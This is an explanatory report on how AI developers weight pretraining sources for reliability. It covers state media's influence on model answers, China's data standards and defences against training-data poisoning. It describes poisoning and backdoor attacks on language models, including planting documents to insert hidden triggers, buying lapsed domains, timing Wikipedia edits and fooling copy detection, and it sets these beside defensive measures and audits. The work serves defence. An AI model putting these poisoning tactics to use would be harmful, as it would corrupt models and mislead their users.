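The FTC's strongest argument is that competing agencies may be colluding when they agree to avoid the same sites, even if their list is accurate. NewsGuard can answer that Ferguson had publicly attacked its ratings before the FTC demanded the records. The settlement also restricts an agency that uses reliability ratings without any agreement with competitors.

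So far NewsGuard has not won in court. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied its request for a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. The ruling doesn't settle whether the FTC retaliated. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). The appeals judges also questioned its lawyer about harm (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

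Another group, the advocacy organisation Media Matters, did better in a related case. A judge found in 2025 that the FTC's wider probe was retaliation against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Extends Ad Boycott Probe a Judge Said Violates Free Speech* (2026). *D.C. Circuit Won’t Stay Injunction In Dispute With FTC* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that a divided appeals panel refused that October to suspend an injunction protecting the group.

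The settlement doesn't apply to AI developers. But advertisers help pay for the ratings, so fewer advertising customers could mean fewer rated sites for developers who want to use the ratings in training.

### State media in training data

A government can also influence models by filling the web with its own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied the case of China in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They looked for five-word sequences shared between news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated and CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

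About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX matched, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

To test the effect of state-coordinated media, the team continued pretraining Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that other Chinese text had less effect, so the change didn't come simply from training on more Chinese. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

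The same 6,400 documents would probably have a smaller effect in an ordinary corpus than in this experiment, because they would be scattered among billions of others. The team therefore also tested commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English and comparing the answers. The newsletter article *State Media Influences LLM Responses* gives these results for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

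| Questions | Judge | Chinese answer more favorable |
|---|---|---|
| About China | Bilingual people | 75.3% |
| About other countries | Bilingual people | 52.8% |
| Real users' political questions, Claude 3 Sonnet | Language model | Nearly 75% |
| Real users' political questions, GPT-4o | Language model | About 68% |

In the first row, the judges compared how favorable the answers were to China, and in the second, how favorable they were to the country in question. The difference between these rows suggests that the models don't just sound more positive in Chinese. Chinese text on the web could still favor the government for reasons other than state media, such as censors deleting criticism. The commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests they were trained on such text but not that it caused the difference between languages.

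The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues tested 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers in the local language were more favorable than its English answers 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom, compared with 54% for those with the most. The team acknowledges this result is only a correlation.

Messing, a member of the team, repeated the audits on models available in 2026. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, and the newer models reproduced state media phrases much more often than the older ones. Every model was still more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

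The mix of languages in a corpus acts as a kind of source weight. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, a model limited to Russian and English. It may lean further towards the outlook of Russian writers because a larger part of its training data is in Russian.

Lowering the weight of state media's own websites would only partly solve the problem. Brandon Stewart, another member of the team, points out that newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages repeat the same phrasing until it looks like part of the wider information environment. Suppose 24% of the documents about a leader contain state text, and a developer cuts the weight of state media sites to a quarter. The share would fall to 7% if all the matching documents were on those sites, but only to 16% if half of them were elsewhere. (If the developer instead gave state media sites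 a weight of 4, perhaps because they looked professional, the share could rise to 56%.)

State-controlled outlets can still publish reliable information, such as flood warnings. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, labels outlets by type but does not rate their truthfulness. A developer could use such labels to limit any one government's influence, but would need other evidence to score reliability.

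### China's rules on training sources

China has gone further than funding media, by issuing national standards on which sources developers should train on. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) took effect in November 2025, together with a broader standard for AI services. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the broader one as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Their main requirements for sources are:

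- Developers must sample a source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", they must not train on it.
- Each type of data, such as text in one language, must have several sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of it.
- Developers who use foreign data must combine it with a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. Neither standard says what proportion is reasonable. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as foreign.
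- Developers must record the web addresses of the sites they use and keep the address with each web sample.

The 5% rule sets a source's weight to zero, mostly for reasons other than accuracy. The prohibited content includes "false and harmful information", incitement to subvert state power, and harm to the national image. An accurate report about official corruption could therefore count against a newspaper. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of an earlier draft of the training data standard, says the draft's definition of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

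The 1% rule is hard to interpret. If every website were a separate source, a corpus could use no more than 100 websites in each language. The rule makes more sense for large datasets and suppliers, but under the broader standard, a domain name can be a source.

Developers must also assess whether their training data is truthful, but the standard gives no method or minimum score. The compliance test only checks whether they carried out an assessment. Keeping the web addresses could be more useful, because developers and inspectors could then trace a document to its source, and developers could weight or label it by reliability.

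These are recommended standards, and CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the broader one while companies compete fiercely. But that standard is meant to support the official registration of AI services, which gives companies a reason to follow it. China's regulations separately require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

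In the United States, the FTC asked for public comments in July 2026 on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a strong critic of the agency, argues that the statement would let the FTC punish models for answers it considers "woke". The dispute is about models' answers, but a developer who feared a penalty could respond by changing how it weights its pretraining sources.

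### Who should do the rating

Supporters of expert lists can point out that someone is responsible for each rating and has to explain it. When the Free Beacon challenged an example of alleged misinformation in its NewsGuard profile, NewsGuard agreed to remove the example without admitting a factual error. A site can't challenge a quality classifier's score in this way.

The main objection to relying on one firm's ratings is that its mistakes would affect every model that used them. Mike Benz, a former State Department official who campaigns against online censorship, fears that a biased private firm could effectively control the sources AI relies on. Relying on one firm also makes political pressure more effective, since a government that disliked its ratings would only have to restrict that firm's customers.

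Using several competing lists would reduce both risks, but it probably wouldn't change most weights, because raters largely agree on which sites are more reliable. It would help most with sites they sharply disagree about, such as Common Dreams, where a developer could use a neutral weight instead of choosing a side. Someone would still have to decide who qualifies as a rater, and a government or political party could easily publish a list of its own.

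A developer who scored claims instead of sources, perhaps with a judge model like the one Tan and colleagues used, could keep an accurate Newsmax article and reject a false one from *China Daily*. But claim scoring has the same difficulty as NewsGuard when evidence is missing, and it can miss misleading framing, such as that in the bushfire posts Tian and Rizoiu tested.

A judge model may also have learned a government's version of events from state media, and the results from Waight and colleagues suggest that its scores could depend on the language of the text. Claim scoring is therefore most useful for facts that people can check independently, such as dates and official statistics. Developers would still need source ratings for many other claims.

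Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, proposes not rating Chinese outlets, arguing that nobody can measure the truthfulness of a state-controlled outlet there. A browser extension could do this by leaving a site's score blank, but in pretraining every document gets a weight, so a developer who declined to rate *China Daily* would still have to decide how much the model should learn from it.

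## Making source weights harder to game

A developer can favor some sources and still limit what anyone gains by planting documents in them. The simplest way is to limit how often the model trains on each document. In the running example, the model trains four times on the favored reference works and 0.22 times, on average, on an ordinary page. With a limit of two passes, the reference works use 40 billion tokens of the budget, and each ordinary page gets an average of 260/980, or about 0.27, passes. A poisoner who wants 250 exposures then needs to plant 125 documents in the reference works instead of 63. However, the reference works also supply only 13% of the training text instead of 27%.

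### Capping a source's share

A limit on passes doesn't help against someone who controls a favored site and can add as many pages as they like. To stop this, the developer can cap the share of training text that any one source supplies. If B is the training budget in tokens, C is the cap and K is the number of sources an intruder controls, then

planted tokens ≤ K · C · B

If a model trains on 300 billion tokens and each source is capped at 0.01% of them, one compromised source can supply at most 30 million tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues changed models' beliefs by planting 0.1% of the corpus, which would be 300 million tokens here. Without a cap, an intruder could reach that amount by adding 75 million tokens to one highly weighted site, if the model trained on that site's text four times. With the cap, the intruder would need to compromise ten sites.

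The cap does little against hidden triggers. Thirty million tokens allows 30,000 exposures to a 1,000-token document, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. To keep an intruder below 250 exposures, the developer would have to cap each source at 250,000 tokens, or about 60 such documents at four passes each. That limit would remove most of the text from almost every useful site.

Even the looser cap is too strict for some legitimate sources. Olmo 3's pool held 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and a cap of 30 million tokens would let in less than 1% of them. The developer would probably exempt Wikipedia, and the exemption would make it an even better target for manipulation.

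An intruder can also get around a cap by using many domains. The Pravda network's 150 or so sites could supply up to 1.5% of the training text, if they had enough text. Capping owners instead of domains would prevent this, but ownership is often hard to establish. Sites can list the organizations they belong to in a file called trust.txt, which about 3,000 publishers had adopted by 2024, but the operators of a deceptive network have no reason to disclose its other sites.

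### Waiting, and checking for changes

A delay between publication and inclusion gives other people time to remove bad text. On Wikipedia, attackers can time their edits to the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculated the benefit of copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a single malicious edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). An attacker could reduce that protection by using new accounts to restore the edit each time someone removed it.

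If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day instead, it would have to limit corrections to trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text. Both methods work less well for articles that few people read, for languages with few moderators, and for changes that look correct to a human reviewer.

Most websites have no volunteers checking for vandalism, so waiting helps only if someone checks the page again. A developer could compare two crawls a month apart and keep only the text that appears in both. This would remove spam comments that moderators deleted in the meantime, but it would also remove recent news. It wouldn't stop someone who bought a lapsed domain, since the new owner can leave the pages up as long as necessary.

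Dates are more useful against that attack. A developer who records when the crawler fetched each page can give pages newer than the site's last rating a default weight until someone rates the site again. The European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends scraping reliable sources, timestamping the data and validating it before training. These recommendations are meant to keep personal data accurate, but the same records would help here.

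Content hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, protect datasets that consist of web addresses only if users check them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, they found only one script per dataset that could verify them.

Some hashes still match after harmless changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that also matches. Web pages change constantly, so a developer could score a page again when its hash changes instead of discarding it. A matching hash shows only that a page is unchanged, so it gives no protection if the page was already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

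### Corroboration by independent sources

A developer could also give more weight to claims that several sites support. Agreement is good evidence only if the sites reached their answers independently, but false stories often spread by copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs.

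In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, showed how to detect copying through shared errors. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two independent sites will therefore often agree on the right answer, but they will rarely make the same mistake. The odds that one of two sites copied from the other are

odds = α/(1 − α) · (1 − c + c/(1 − ε))^k_t · (1 − c + cn/ε)^k_f · (1 − c)^k_d

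- α is the probability of copying before anyone looks at the evidence.
- c is the share of a copier's answers that it copied.
- ε is how often an independent answer is wrong.
- n is the number of possible wrong answers.
- k_t, k_f and k_d count the questions on which the two sites share a correct answer, share a wrong answer, and disagree.

In a test on bookstores, the researchers set α, c and ε to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and n to 100, so the odds start at 0.25. Each shared correct answer multiplies them by 1.2, each shared error multiplies them by 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

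Suppose eight websites give the year a dam opened. Five give 1962 and three give 1926, so 1962 wins a simple vote, but four of the five copied the fifth. To detect the copying, a developer compares the sites' answers to ten other questions with known answers.

1. The five sites give identical answers to all ten questions, including the same two errors. For each pair, the odds of copying are 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 400², or about 170,000 to 1.
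2. The other three sites also make two errors each, but all on different questions. Each pair shares six correct answers and disagrees on four questions. The odds of copying are 0.25 × 1.2⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 1 to 840.
3. The developer counts one of the five sites as a full vote. Each further site counts only by the probability that it didn't copy from any site already counted, which gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.002 = 1.25 votes for 1962.
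4. The three independent sites get almost 3 votes, so 1926 wins.

If the developer knew that all four had copied directly from the fifth, each would count for 0.2. The total for 1962 would then be 1.8, which still loses.

Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the method estimates which sites copied which, recounts the votes, and uses the winning answers to estimate the copying again. It has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise the most copied site's answers win the early votes, its errors are treated as correct, and the sites that repeat them no longer look like copiers.

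The bookstore test used author listings from 877 online stores for 1,263 computer science books. The researchers checked 100 of the results against the books' covers.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| More weight for accurate stores | 79% |
| Less weight for copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Being copied by other stores did not indicate that a store was accurate. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right just 58% of the time.

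The researchers also simulated attacks by adding fake sites to 25 others, only five of which were independent. If the fake sites copied everything from one another, even 1,000 couldn't change a single fact. But six were enough when they copied only half their answers and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if their original source was right about everything except the target fact and they copied 80% of its answers. Changing five facts this way took more than 700 sites.

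An attacker who wants to spread one important lie can therefore get past this defense by putting it on a few otherwise accurate sites. The method also can't correct a myth that appears on many independent sites. One version avoids mistaking a widespread error for copying, but does so by treating popular answers as more likely to be true.

Comparing sites takes much more computation than counting votes. The full method took about three minutes on 877 stores, which form about 385,000 pairs. The 50 million domains in a monthly web graph would form more than a quadrillion pairs, so a developer could compare only sites that share unusual claims. Weighting by corroboration would also penalize a site that has the only account of a village railway. Giving uncorroborated claims a neutral weight instead of zero would reduce that penalty.

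### Combining people, links and text

Scores based on human ratings, links and text are each vulnerable to different tricks. A site can use a link farm without improving its articles, or publish fluent articles and still get a poor rating from a journalist. Kondrup and colleagues' predictions became only slightly more accurate when they used links as well as text, but the added protection against manipulation could be larger, depending on how the developer combines the scores.

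Suppose a propaganda site scores 0.1 with human raters, 0.9 for links and 0.8 for text. The average is 0.6, so the attacker has made up for a low rating by raising the two scores that are easier to game. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, the site gets 0.1. But a good site with few links also gets a low weight.

An attacker can still defeat all three scores by taking over a real site. Someone who buys a respected local newspaper gets its rating, its incoming links and its archive of well-written articles. All three scores are high because they are based on the previous owner's work.

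A developer could reset a site's weight to the default when the site changes hands or its content suddenly changes. That would penalize honest sales too, and it wouldn't catch a hacker or a bribed editor, who can add text without a change of ownership. A patient buyer could also keep the staff and publish accurate news around a few false stories. A cap on the site's share of the training data would still limit the amount of planted text.

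### Scoring authors, sections and revisions

Scoring units smaller than a domain makes it harder to exploit the domain's reputation. If a newspaper's coupon section has its own score, its weight doesn't rise because the news pages are reliable. If the text extractor separates comments from the article, the developer can drop them or give them a lower weight, which would stop most of the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied.

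WikiTrust, a tool from the University of California, Santa Cruz, scored every word in a Wikipedia article. A word gained trust as editors with good reputations revised the text around it. Editors gained reputation when their contributions lasted, with partial credit if others kept some of their text. The tool seemed inactive by 2012, but its method would suit snapshots of contributed text. A malicious edit made minutes before a snapshot would have little trust, so a developer could remove it without delaying the rest of the article.

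Accurate new information would also start with low trust. Critics pointed out that WikiTrust measured agreement among editors rather than truth. Editors of controversial articles could lose reputation even when they were right, because others often reversed their edits. An attacker could first build a good reputation by making hundreds of harmless corrections.

Smaller units also provide less evidence. If a developer checks 1,000 facts on a site and finds that 90% are correct, the margin of error is about two percentage points. If the site has 100 sections and the developer checks ten facts in each, the margin for a section with the same accuracy is about 19 points. To compensate, the developer can start each existing section with the domain's score and adjust it as evidence accumulates. New sections should start with a neutral weight, because otherwise a newly rented coupon section would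 start with the newspaper's full weight.

### Auditing the corpus and the model

A developer can find out which attacks would work by planting harmless text. Auditors would put made-up phrases on test sites, or on sites whose owners had agreed, and later search the finished corpus for them. Unlike Graf and colleagues' experiment on stored pages, this would include the effect of moderators and spam filters. If none of 300 texts planted through one route survived, the true survival rate for that route would probably be below 1%. The audit would not test routes that the auditors hadn't thought of.

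Outsiders may be able to detect marked text in a finished model even when they can't search its private training corpus. Bouaziz and colleagues designed a test for whether a company trained a model on a publisher's data. The publisher chooses a secret prompt and a random response, then creates texts that teach a model to connect the two without containing either. After the model's release, the publisher enters the prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A model that hadn't seen the texts would have about a 20 in 49,000 chance of passing for each token, or about 1 in 10¹⁷ for five tokens in a row.

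The test worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when the marked texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, without noticeably lowering benchmark scores. Putting the secret itself in the corpus worked better, but a developer can more easily block a model from repeating memorized text. The publisher also has to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, 0.005% is 250 million tokens, which is more than most publishers could supply.

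To measure what a source contributes, a developer can train small models with and without it. Badoni and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in about 360 GPU-hours, so testing 1,000 sources one at a time would take about 360,000 GPU-hours. It would take less compute to train perhaps 100 models, each on a random half of the sources. The developer could then compare the average result of the 50 or so models trained on a given source with the average of the rest. The results would be noisy, and a source may not affect small models the way it affects large ones. Leaving out one site of a propaganda network might also change nothing if the other sites make the same claims.

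In the last kind of audit, auditors start with a model's false answer and look for the documents that caused it. The easiest method is to search for the answer's wording. This works well for text that auditors can already describe, such as the tarpit page and the Chinese state media phrases that researchers found in public datasets in 2026. But a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer, since the model may have learned the claim elsewhere.

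Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also show that a model can learn to produce wording that is missing from the corpus. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model to give secret responses, and Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to make a model answer in German. A word search would have found neither the secret responses nor any German in the lists.

Another approach estimates how training on a document would change the model's answer. Write ∇ℓ(a) for the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the loss on the answer, and ∇ℓ(d) for the same on the document. A small training step of size η on the document then changes the loss on the answer by about

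−η · ∇ℓ(a) · ∇ℓ(d)

The documents that lower the loss most are the most suspicious. This method might catch the texts that Bouaziz and colleagues designed to push a model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret would. But the calculation takes a lot of compute for billions of documents, and it only measures a document's effect at one point in training, when the document may have had its effect much earlier. A developer who needed to be sure would have to train again without the suspected documents.

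### Secret or public scores

Keeping the source weights secret makes an attack less efficient. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respectable sites are in the favored group. An attacker who knows which ones gets four exposures for each document planted there, while one who has to guess gets an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.6. Google had a similar reason for not revealing the signals behind Penguin.

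Even if the weights are secret, attackers can easily guess some favored sources, such as Wikipedia. An attacker could also plant a different marked text on each of several sites and test which ones the next model had learned. Secrecy hurts honest publishers more than attackers, because publishers can't challenge a score they don't know about. Outsiders also can't check whether the scores favor one political side or leave out whole languages.

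The EU requires some disclosure, but not of the weights. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

- For websites that the company crawled itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
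- Companies must name large public datasets, and if they used only part of one, describe their general approach to selecting it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a company that gets all its web text there doesn't have to list any domains.
- Companies don't have to give the exact mix of sources. For the total amount of text, they choose one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

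Because the list depends on size, it could omit a small site that the model trained on four times. The Commission deliberately treats the details of how companies curate their data as protected trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that companies tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that it was unclear how to measure size and whether the 10% applied to each type of content separately.

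Compliance has been poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. In August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reported that no company had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so outsiders couldn't look up the pages.

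By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that still lacked one. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the French developer Pleias got an A+ for both. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

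California also requires summaries of training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked an appeals court in November to block the state from enforcing the law against it.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that transparency mandates won't make companies accountable while their practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. This applies to source weights, since even a complete list of domains wouldn't show which ones a developer favored or why.

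A developer could publish its scoring criteria, let each site's owner see and appeal the site's own score, and keep the signals used to detect manipulation private. Outside auditors could see all the weights and check them for bias. An attacker who owned a site could still see which changes raised its score, so the developer should update the scores only occasionally.
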